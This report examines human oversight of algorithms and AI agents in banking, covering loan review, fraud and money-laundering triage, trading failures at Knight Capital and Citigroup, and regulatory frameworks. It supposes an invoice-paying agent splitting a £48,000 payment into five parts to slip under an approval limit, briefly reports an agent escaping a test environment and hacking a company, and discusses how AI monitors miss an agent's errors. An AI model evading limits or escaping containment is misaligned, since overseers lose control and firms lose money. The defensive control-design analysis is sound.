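That measure suits a model that approves everyone with a default risk below 50%, but the hairdresser's bank has a cut-off of 9%. Her 11% estimate has an entropy of only 0.5, so the measure would not flag her case. It would flag applicants at 40%, even though the bank would refuse them by a wide margin. A lender should instead estimate how likely the true risk is to fall on the other side of the cut-off from the model's estimate.

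Whichever measure a bank uses, some groups may be over-represented among the uncertain cases. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants have long credit histories in the country and 2,000 are recent immigrants. If the model is uncertain about 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, the 1,000 uncertain cases are 400 applicants with long credit histories and 600 immigrants. If the bank withholds those predictions, an immigrant is six times as likely to wait for a manual decision, which may depend on which officer takes the file.

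Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the firm can justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think reducing wrong decisions could be a legitimate aim. But the bank would have to show that unaided officers make fewer errors in these cases, and explain why it did not choose a less harmful alternative, such as improving the model's estimates for the group or adding a warning. They consider direct discrimination unlikely in either treatment because uncertainty is not a close enough proxy for a protected characteristic.

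They conclude that the warning is legally preferable, since everyone goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction. But the warning can still lead to discrimination. Suppose half of the uncertain recommendations in each group are approvals, and the flag leads officers to refuse 10% of those. Then 30 of the 2,000 immigrants (1.5%) would be refused a loan because of the flag, compared with 20 of the 8,000 other applicants (0.25%), even though officers reacted to it in the same way for both groups. The gap would be wider if officers were also prejudiced against immigrants.

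Sargeant and colleagues doubt that officers' overrides would correct the model's bias. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. But that study examined judges' bail decisions, so it is weaker evidence about lenders than they suggest.

Experiments outside finance have had mixed results on how withholding an AI's predictions affects people's accuracy. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, found that people became significantly more accurate when they knew the system had deferred to them but couldn't see its prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding doubtful predictions from clinicians partly offset the harm from inaccurate AI, but clinicians who knew that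 the AI had abstained missed significantly more true cases.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Participants were checking facts online, according to the August 2026 version of the paper. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. An earlier radiology study by Agarwal and co-authors, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concluded that each case should usually go either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, unless radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly.

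Showing the prediction with a warning seems the safer starting point for a British lender because of the legal argument. The lender should still compare how often flagged approvals turn into refusals in each group, and remove the flag if it mainly makes officers refuse good borrowers.

### Own judgement first or recommendation first

Reviewers who see a recommendation first may anchor on it. Sargeant and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on screens that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. These screens reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them less. The experiment with conversational explanations showed that people can still be swayed after committing to an answer.

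An early judgement also records what the reviewer would have decided alone, so the bank can check whether seeing the recommendation led her to correct her mistakes or abandon good decisions. If each early judgement takes three extra minutes, collecting one for all 1,000 uncertain cases uses 50 of the 200 hours. Collecting them for a random tenth of the cases takes five hours and still gives the bank 100 comparisons.

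### What explanations did for fraud analysts

Two experiments tested explanations on professional fraud analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts reviewed real purchases from an online retailer. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the algorithm's fraud score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanations listed the six facts that most affected the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The researchers used three common methods to produce these lists.

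Jesus and colleagues had selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts but kept the real fraud rate of 15%. They gave each analyst purchases that were new to them, let analysts escalate doubtful ones to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and added explanations that listed random or irrelevant facts.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, half fraudulent | Time per purchase | Accuracy, 15% fraudulent | Time per purchase |
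|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62% | 60 seconds | 77% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 seconds | 82% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 seconds | 81–83% | 58–67 seconds |
| Details, score and random explanation | – | – | 83% | 56 seconds |
| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | – | – | 81% | 62 seconds |

The score seemed to reduce accuracy in the first experiment and raise it in the second. The second result is a better guide to normal work because analysts used to a low fraud rate might well misjudge an artificial sample. Even so, someone who approved every purchase in the second experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts, but would have stopped no fraud.

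Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the money lost. After consulting the analysts, they counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked sale as 0.8 times. By this measure, neither the score nor the explanations made a significant difference. The score had improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing wrongly blocked sales, which cost less than missed frauds.

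The score saved an average of 28 seconds per purchase. It also cut escalations from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%, and the reported times appear to include an extra ten minutes for each escalation. If so, the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. Practice may account for some of the rest, since the analysts always worked without the score first.

In the second experiment, the analysts were slower with explanations than with the score alone, and their decisions were not measurably better. Random explanations did about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts felt sure of between 27% and 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. If a bank asked its analysts whether explanations helped, their answers would probably mislead it. With only three analysts, neither experiment can rule out a modest benefit for others, but together they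 give a bank little reason to pay for this kind of explanation.

One likely reason is that the analysts already looked at the facts in the list. In interviews, they asked for more context, such as how highlighted facts related to past decisions, and for a screen that put the relevant details first. Similar help has worked better in other settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited passages in court files, for example to show whether a claimant had proved its ownership of a debt. The citations gave reviewers evidence they could check, rather than only an explanation of how a model reached its score. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and review time fell by over 25%. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a small study of computer security alerts, pointing analysts to the relevant features raised accuracy from 65% to 87%, although the gain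 disappeared in a later round with a different version of the tool.

### Confidence scores, reasons, buttons and batches

Showing confidence scores can lead reviewers to put in less effort when the algorithm is confident, as it did in the fact-checking experiment. Good routing avoids much of this problem because people never see the cases where the algorithm is confident. For the cases they do see, a frequency such as "11 in 100 similar applicants defaulted" is probably easier to use than an entropy value, since people often struggle to interpret measures of uncertainty.

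Confidence scores also need to be accurate for each group. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in 10,000 cases and is right in 9,000 of them. It could still be right in 92% of the 9,000 cases that come from one group and only 72% of the 1,000 that come from another. Reviewers who trust the 90% figure will check too few of the second group's cases.

Banks often require reviewers to give reasons only when they override a recommendation, which makes accepting it less work. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recording why the reviewer agreed or disagreed, along with the model's uncertainty and whether she saw a warning. They think requiring reasons is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but say researchers still need to find out which forms of documentation improve decisions. A reviewer can paste "consistent with policy" into 100 files, but if she must select the document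 that settled the case, it is harder to answer without opening that document.

A preselected "accept" button has the same drawback as requiring a reason only for overrides, because both make accepting easier than overriding. Neither fraud experiment varied the buttons, but the labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that such differences in effort matter. A bank can reasonably leave both buttons unselected and make each decision take the same number of clicks, since this costs almost nothing. To test the change, it could keep half its reviewers on the old screen for a month and compare how many errors each half corrects.

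Batch size affects what reviewers notice and how easily they can skip cases. Ten payments to the same new account may look harmless individually but suspicious side by side. But if reviewers can settle a whole batch with one click, they may sign off on cases without reading them, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with insurance claims. Reviewers should see related cases together but have to decide each one separately.

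### Money-laundering alerts

According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), an analyst who reviews a money-laundering alert can close it if the behaviour has an innocent explanation, escalate it for deeper investigation, or report it as suspicious. Most alerts are false, and there are often too many of them.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses hypothetical volumes to show how alerts can exceed what analysts can review. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each alert and has six productive hours a day can review 18 alerts daily. In one scenario, a system of fixed rules raises about 533,000 alerts a day, which would require nearly 30,000 analysts. A team of realistic size would have to pick alerts arbitrarily, and its choices would bias the record of what laundering looks like.

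Better routing can give analysts more useful alerts and fewer wasted ones. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a model for detecting money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. When it replaced a system of rules, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89%. Useful alerts therefore rose from roughly 129 a month to 269, while wasted ones fell from about 82 to 33. Analysts also said that summaries written by a language model made triage less tiring. However, if the analysts' own verdicts determined which alerts counted as worthwhile, persuasive summaries could have raised that share without more mules being caught.

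Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of this work because true cases are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are true cases. A careful analyst who escalates 14 of them, and mistakenly escalates 49 of the other 980, is right 94.5% of the time. A colleague who closes every alert unread is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 true cases.

Feedback pushes the careful analyst towards her colleague's habits. Investigators tell her about the 49 innocent customers she escalated, but probably nobody finds out about the six launderers whose alerts she closed. She can reduce her known mistakes by closing more alerts. A bank that also measures her by the number of alerts she clears gives her another reason to do so.

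Learning to defer has the same problem. To predict when an analyst will be right, the model needs records of when she was right in the past. If the bank records every closed alert as innocent, she will appear never to have closed one wrongly, and the model will send her more alerts of the kind she misses. A detection model trained on the same records will learn to rank customers like those she wrongly cleared as safe. *TRACK* (2026), which presents a model for ranking suspicious accounts and transactions, warns that real laundering data contain noise and reporting delays that artificial data may lack. It also says that analysts should not treat the rankings as proof, since a false alarm can lead to an investigation or restrictions on an innocent customer's account.

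Withholding uncertain predictions looks riskier here than in lending. The clinicians who knew the AI had abstained missed more true cases, and a missed case is the error a bank is least likely to discover. Analysts may not react as clinicians did, but a bank should test that before withholding predictions from them. Meanwhile, it can show analysts why an alert fired and link to the transactions behind it.

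The screen should also make closing an alert at least as much work as escalating it. It could require an analyst who closes an alert to identify the evidence for the innocent explanation, such as an invoice that matches the payment. This is harder than it sounds because rules against tipping off suspects limit what she can ask the customer. She often can't phone the customer, which is how a loan officer gains an advantage over the algorithm.

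The bank has to recheck closed alerts to find the ones that were closed wrongly. In the example, the careful analyst closed 937 alerts, including six true cases. If a second analyst rechecks 100 at random, there is about a 50% chance that the sample contains none of the six. Rechecking the closed alerts with the highest risk scores should find more true cases for the same effort. The bank also needs a smaller random sample, because launderers whose methods the model has not learned to recognise may have low scores.

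## Supervising systems that act before a person can review them

A loan officer can take another hour to read a file because the bank does not lend until she decides. A card payment or a share order can't wait that long, so staff can only supervise the system that handles it.

A reviewer decides whether the recommendation in a single file is right. A supervisor watches a process in which nearly everything is right, and has to notice a fault without being told where to look, understand it well enough to choose a response, and stop the process in time. The damage grows until the supervisor acts, whereas a delay in reviewing a case keeps a customer waiting.

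More of the work in finance is moving towards supervising AI. In the foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, a 2026 study of AI in financial services, Sheldon Mills writes that as AI goes from recommending to acting, risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. The law firm HSF Kramer summarises the review's five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, the AI acts and a person signs off on key steps. At the fifth, the AI carries out approved actions and keeps a log, and the person only observes.

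### Time to harm and time to stop

Let D be the time until someone notices a fault, U the time that person needs to understand it and decide what to do, and S the time it takes to stop the system. Let H be the time until the losses exceed what the institution can accept. Supervision works only if

D + U + S < H.

Suppose a bank's payment system starts sending duplicate payments of £500 each at 40 a minute, or £20,000 a minute. If the bank can accept a loss of £100,000, it has five minutes (H) to stop them. The alert takes two minutes to fire, and the supervisor takes six to work out what is happening. She then spends ten minutes finding the manager who can authorise a shutdown, and the shutdown takes another minute. By then, 19 minutes have passed and the bank has sent £380,000 in duplicate payments.

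| Arrangement | Minutes until the stop | Sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor needs a manager's permission | 19 | £380,000 |
| Supervisor can stop the system herself | 9 | £180,000 |
| The same, with a limit of 10 payments a minute | 9 | £45,000 |
| The same limit, and the system pauses when the alert fires | 2 | £10,000 |

The limit of 10 payments a minute raises H from five minutes to 20, so even the slow process that needs a manager's permission would finish just in time. The automatic pause stops payments before the supervisor investigates, so the supervisor can take six minutes, or an hour, to understand the fault while no money is leaving. However, false alarms also hold up good payments. This hardly matters for supplier invoices, but a trading firm that pauses in a falling market may be stuck with shares it wanted to sell.

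### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the trouble began with a software update for its order router, which ran on eight servers. A technician installed the new program on seven servers but missed the eighth, and no colleague checked the work.

The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the market until the order was complete. The update reused a switch that had once activated a routine called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had traded, without retesting Power Peg. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending smaller orders because it could no longer detect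 when a customer's order was complete.

The router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a firm willing to lose $5 million would have had half a minute to notice, understand and stop the fault. The average is only a rough guide, since the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could exit its positions, but no plausible team could have diagnosed this fault that quickly.

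Knight's staff had a chance to find the problem earlier. From about 8.01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to activate Power Peg as well, and the problem got worse. Had the staff disconnected the router first, a wrong diagnosis would have delayed the repair without adding to the losses.

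Knight also had a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff relied on a monitoring screen that neither displayed the limit nor raised an alert. Knight needed an automatic limit on the running total, because the individual orders were so small that a limit on order size would probably not have helped.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

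On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the final notices that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2024, the trader typed 58 million in the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

When a Citigroup trader mistakenly entered an order to sell a $444 billion basket of shares, a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed it without reading the rest, which the system allowed. Citigroup's other controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells large orders in portions over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the amount the trader had intended to sell,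 before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order.

The person who made the mistake also stopped it. The regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. They found that it lacked a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and that the staff monitoring trading were slow to escalate alerts.

Citigroup was lucky in its choice of algorithm. The algorithm traded gradually, so it had sold less than 1% of what it had received before the cancellation. The bank presumably chose it to get good prices, but its slow pace also delayed the harm.

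### Soft blocks, hard blocks and kill switches

A soft block lets the user reconsider, so it works only if the user reads the message and the message makes the mistake obvious. Citigroup's 711 warnings all came from one wrong entry, and a single line showing the basket's total value would have been more useful. Better still, the screen could have asked the trader to type the intended value in dollars. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the system could have refused an order that did not match.

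Soft blocks also have to be rare. Suppose a trading desk enters 20,000 orders a year, of which ten contain a serious mistake in size. If a warning appears on 4,000 orders, at least 3,990 are false, and traders will learn to click through them. If the bank raises the threshold so that the warning appears on only 100 orders, including eight of the ten mistakes, 8% of warnings are real. That is enough to make a trader look, but the bank needs another way to catch the other two mistakes.

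A hard block doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it should be set above the largest genuine order expected. If the desk's largest genuine order is $800 million, a hard block at $2 billion delays no genuine orders and still stops a $444 billion order. Someone outside the desk should be able to lift the block for a particular order. If the only way to place an unusually large order is to raise the limit for everyone, the limit will tend to stay high afterwards.

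Trading rules already require many of these controls. The table compares the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, with the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading. Britain kept a version of the EU regulation after Brexit.

| Control | SEC rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order leaves | Credit or capital thresholds, and checks on price, size and duplicates | Price ranges, and maximum values, volumes and numbers of messages |
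| Many small orders | Size and price checks can cover a short period as well as single orders | A strategy that has run a set number of times stops until a designated person restarts it |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately | Alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Kill switch | No explicit requirement | The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once |
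| Control over the limits | The broker must keep direct and exclusive control | Exceptions are temporary and need a risk management check and a designated person's approval |

Knight and Citigroup were both subject to rules of this kind when they made their mistakes. The EU explicitly requires a kill switch, which addresses the gap that hurt Knight most. But cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm also needs a plan for the positions that remain.

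A kill switch is useful only if the supervisor is willing to use it. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, a needless stop costs £20,000 in delayed business, and an unstopped fault costs £500,000. Over ten alarms, a supervisor who stops the system every time costs the bank £180,000 in needless stops and saves it £500,000. She is right to stop the system at each alarm, even though most of the stops will prove needless. But if her manager complains after each false alarm, she will soon start waiting for proof of a fault before she stops the system.

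The bank should therefore put her authority in writing, including the right to act before she knows the cause, and judge her on what she knew at the time. It should also run unannounced drills on a test copy of the system, at night and on public holidays as well as in office hours, to measure how long staff take to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the system. If a drill takes 19 minutes and H is five minutes, the bank needs tighter limits or an automatic stop, because practice alone will not close a 14-minute gap.

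### Giving an AI agent limited powers

An AI agent can act at high volume, as Knight's router did, and misread an instruction, as Citigroup's trader did. It can also reach a result by steps that nobody foresaw. According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB's June draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene.

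Suppose the hairdresser's bank has an agent that pays the bank's own suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, checks it against the purchase order, then prepares and sends the payment. It does not need to add suppliers, change their bank details or see customers' accounts, so the bank should not give it permission to do these things. Limiting permissions in this way protects the bank even when nobody is watching the agent.

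Limits on an agent have to come from systems that the agent can't alter. A spending limit written into an agent's instructions resembles a soft block, because the agent may misread or bypass it. The payment system can instead enforce that limit as a hard block. CNA links policymakers' growing concern about agents to incidents such as one in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

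The FSB draft lists further controls on agents that handle money. A firm can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It can keep agents out of the payment system, so a person has to execute each payment. It can also give every agent its own identifier and keep a log of its transactions, the tools and data it used, and its main intermediate steps. If the invoice agent starts opening customer records, staff should be able to see this in the log before any payment looks wrong.

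Ordinary technical monitoring would miss that kind of fault. National Law Review notes, in its account of new OCC guidance, that an AI system may keep running normally in a technical sense while it takes harmful actions. A supervisor whose screen shows only that the agent is online and fast would have seen nothing wrong with Knight's router either. Supervisors need business figures, such as the total paid in the past hour compared with the same hour last week.

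The bank can gain the most time by making the agent's steps reversible. If the agent's payments wait in a queue for 30 minutes, even the supervisor who needs 19 minutes can cancel them all. Few suppliers would notice the delay. A bank can't delay a transfer that the customer expects within seconds, which is a reason to set tighter limits on such transfers.

Permissions also go out of date. The FSB's final report says an agent's actions and capabilities can change if it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An agent that could only draft payments poses a different risk once someone connects it to the payment system, even though the model is the same.

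### AI that monitors AI

No team can read every step that hundreds of agents take. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board accepts that monitoring may have to be continuous or that AI may have to do it, but the firm and its staff would remain accountable. The board calls one such arrangement "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

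A second AI can monitor the agent by comparing every payment with its invoice within seconds, which cuts D. How much safety this adds depends on whether the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong payments, the monitor catches 90, and a person reviewing the rest catches 40% of them, so six get through. If the monitor is built on the same model as the agent, the ten it misses are likely to be the ones that look most convincing. The person may then catch only one, and nine get through.

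A monitor that uses a different model, or simple rules where these are enough, is less likely to share the agent's blind spots. It should also read the invoice itself instead of relying on the agent's summary. If the agent has misread £4,800 as £48,000, its summary will probably contain the same error.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, mainly the generative and agentic systems that its April guidance leaves out. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence and doesn't imply that the systems surpass people.

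The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a system's failure or misuse, rather than on how advanced the technology is. It says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four risk tiers.

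| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with some autonomy, is hard to reverse and has a large impact | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, decisions on money-laundering alerts |
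| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, and is reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools |

At the hairdresser's bank, software that summarises her accounts for the loan officer would be in Tier 3. It would move to Tier 2 if it also recommended whether to lend, and to Tier 1 if it approved loans by itself within seconds. The tiers are only illustrations, and the framework has no scoring formula or fixed set of controls for each tier (National Law Review, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for examiners to weigh, including autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data.

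The method can place a system in too low a tier if it counts human approval that involves no real review. If the loan officer approves every summary without opening the accounts, the software in effect determines the bank's view of the borrower, and Tier 3 understates the risk. The OCC does not accept "a nominal click" as oversight, and according to National Law Review it expects reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does. Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep records of approvals and interventions as evidence of the oversight they claim.

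For the most consequential and autonomous systems, a bank may test how it would detect, contain and suspend one that fails, and how it would recover afterwards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for agents that act incorrectly among its notable themes. A bank can't switch off a customer's own agent, so if one misbehaves, the bank can only limit or withdraw its access to the account.

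The framework does not bind banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Since 2 November 2026, OCC examiners have been able to issue a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice that a bank must fix something, only for an actual breach of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring note that departing from the framework is not enough by itself. An examiner who finds staff approving an agent's payments without checking them could therefore raise the problem, but might have to connect it to a breach or a serious financial risk before requiring a change.

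### The FSB's final advice and Singapore's guidance

According to CNA, the FSB's final report of October 2026 advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The report drops the June draft's suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

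The withdrawal makes sense because a bank controls its employees partly through things an agent lacks, such as fear of dismissal and a shared understanding of what a rule is for. A new clerk who can approve payments up to £10,000 doesn't need to be told that approving ten payments of £9,000 to one supplier would defeat the purpose of the limit. Some staff controls are still useful for agents, including separate logins, a responsible manager and access only to what the job requires.

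Singapore's financial and technology regulators have both addressed AI agents. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Reliance includes how autonomous the system is, so an agent that sends payments would rate higher than one that drafts them.

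The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority followed in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It advises organisations to restrict the tools and data that an agent can use, and to define when a person must approve its actions, especially those that are hard to reverse. It also warns that automation bias can undermine these approvals, and recommends monitoring agents after deployment. The FSB, the OCC and Singapore all base the amount of human control on the consequences of a mistake, but none sets a numerical approval limit for banks.

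### Agents already at work in banks

Banking Dive reports that BNY, the US custody bank, has deployed hundreds of what it calls digital employees, and that TD Bank's US business is assessing how agents could change its processes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that BNY's digital employees had their own company logins and human managers, fixed software weaknesses and checked payment instructions. BNY was therefore already using parts of the employee analogy before the FSB proposed and then withdrew it.

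The number of digital employees at a firm is a poor measure of how much autonomy they have. An agent that checks payment instructions for a person to act on can do much less damage than one that sends the money. Very few firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey reported agents with broad autonomy, so most published experience comes from agents that stop to ask for approval. That experience offers little evidence on how well staff supervise agents that act without approval.

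### How often an agent should ask

If an agent asks for approval at every step, the approver soon has too little time to review each request, and the bank is back to rubber-stamping. If the agent rarely asks, harmful actions take effect before anyone has seen them. The bank has to choose a limit between these extremes on how much the agent can do without approval, and it can estimate that limit.

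Suppose the invoice agent sends 1,000 payments a day, and one approver has seven hours to review its requests. On a bad day, ten payments worth £116,000 in total are wrong: six of £1,000, three of £10,000 and one of £80,000. In the table, we assume that the approver catches more mistakes when she has more time for each request.

| Approval needed above | Requests a day | Time for each | Wrong payments she catches, of those she sees | Wrong payments that leave |
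|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 600 | 42 seconds | 15% | £98,600 |
| £5,000 | 60 | 7 minutes | 80% | £28,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | As long as she needs | 90% | £44,000 |

The lowest limit sends every wrong payment to the approver but protects the bank least. The highest gives her plenty of time but lets £36,000 of wrong payments leave without review. With the middle limit, £6,000 of wrong payments leave without review, and she misses another £22,000 on average. The best limit depends on the catch rates, which a real bank would have to measure.

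Payment value alone is also a crude trigger for approval. The bank's monthly rent of £30,000 goes to the same landlord and hardly needs review, while a £3,000 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday may well be fraud. If the bank exempts regular payments of the usual amount and adds a trigger for changed details, the approver may get fewer requests and see more of the mistakes.

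Staff also have to agree on which actions are risky, which is hard. *Agentic Accountability*, which assigns levels of oversight to individual actions, had three people classify real AI incidents independently and reports agreement between 0.58 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A bank that tells its agents to ask before "high-risk" actions should therefore define the term with examples, or its teams will set the triggers differently.

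### A £48,000 invoice in five parts

Suppose an agent needs approval for any payment above £10,000, and an invoice for £48,000 is due by five o'clock, but the approver is out. The agent's goal is to pay invoices on time, so it sends five payments of £9,600, none of which needs approval. Money launderers split deposits in the same way to stay below reporting thresholds, but an agent may do it simply because it works, without intending to deceive anyone.

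Most of the controls described so far would fail. Each payment is below the limit, so neither single nor dual approval applies. The agent is using only the permissions it has, and five payments among 1,000 will barely change the hourly total. The log records everything, but it helps only if someone adds up the payments. The outcome depends on whether the bank applies its limit to each payment or to a combined total.

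| Limit applies to | Payments that leave without approval | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment | Five | £48,000 |
| The day's total for each supplier | One | £9,600 |
| The full value of the invoice | None | £0 |

A daily limit on the total paid to each supplier would hold the second payment, because it would bring the total to £19,200. But the agent could avoid this limit by sending one payment a day for five days, or two agents could each pay part of the invoice if the bank counts their payments separately. A limit on the invoice's full value works in all these cases, provided that every payment must match an invoice and the agent can't edit the invoice records. An agent that could edit them might split the invoice as well.

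Combined limits produce some false alarms. A supplier with 12 genuine invoices of £900 on the same day would exceed the daily total, and the approver would have to review £10,800 of ordinary payments. The bank can reduce false alarms by making the invoice limit the main control and setting the daily total higher, at perhaps £25,000, as a backstop. A monitoring AI could also look for related payments that no fixed rule covers. *Agentic Accountability* names "composition-aware detection" as the most valuable direction for further research, which presumably means judging actions in combination instead of one at a time.

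If the £48,000 invoice was genuine, the supplier received the correct amount on time and the bank lost nothing. The bank should still treat the episode as a control failure, because the agent would have paid a fraudulent invoice in the same five parts. Crowell & Moring report that, under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The bank should change the limit and search the log for earlier split payments. When the agent next asks for approval, the screen should show one request for £48,000 with the invoice attached, since an approver who receives five requests for £9,600 may approve each without adding them up.

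## Testing reviewers and keeping their skill

The best approval limit for the invoice agent depends on how many wrong payments the approver catches. A bank can't get that figure from its ordinary records, which include only the errors somebody found, so it has to test the approver as it would any other control.

### What each measure shows

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
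| Override rate | A change in the model or in the reviewers | Whether the overrides are right |
| Time per case | Reviews too short to be real | Whether a long review achieved anything |
| Agreement between two blind reviewers | Whether the decision depends on who gets the file | Errors that both reviewers make |
| Outcomes after override | Whether the overrides paid off | Wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted |
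| Seeded cases | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that the bank did not seed |

Override rates are easy to collect, but Anna and Ben had the same rate. A change in the rate is more informative than its level. Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* describes an imaginary credit team whose override rate falls sharply over 18 months while the model's accuracy stays the same. A later review finds that the analysts had stopped using their own judgement on unusual cases. The warning is reasonable, but the same fall could also mean that the analysts had learned which of their overrides were wrong. To tell the difference, the bank can check whether the team's catch rate on seeded cases fell too.

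Review times are mainly useful for spotting reviews that were too short. Nobody can open and read a payslip in four seconds, but a file that stays on the screen for 12 minutes may just mean that the reviewer was interrupted. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is better evidence.

Two blind reviewers decide the same case without seeing each other's answer. They can agree often by chance when most files get the same answer. If each approves 95% of files at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two reviewers each approve 95% of files and agree on 92%, kappa is (92 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or 0.16, which is little better than chance. At least one reviewer should also decide without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, since two people who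 accept every recommendation will agree perfectly.

Double review can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 1,000 recommendations, and a senior colleague confirms which of their objections are right. The first finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The first reviewer's catch rate, measured on the errors the second found, is therefore 60%. If that rate holds for all errors, the total is about 24/0.6, or 40. Together they found 32, so about eight remain. If both reviewers mostly found the same obvious errors, the true total is higher than this estimate and their catch rates are lower.

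### Seeded cases

Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 100 seeded errors. Her true catch rate is the share she would catch over a very long series of similar cases. The standard error of her result is √(0.35 × 0.65/100), or 4.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from roughly 26% to 45%. The interval would run from 18% to 57% if she had caught 7 of 20, and from 30% to 40% if she had caught 140 of 400.

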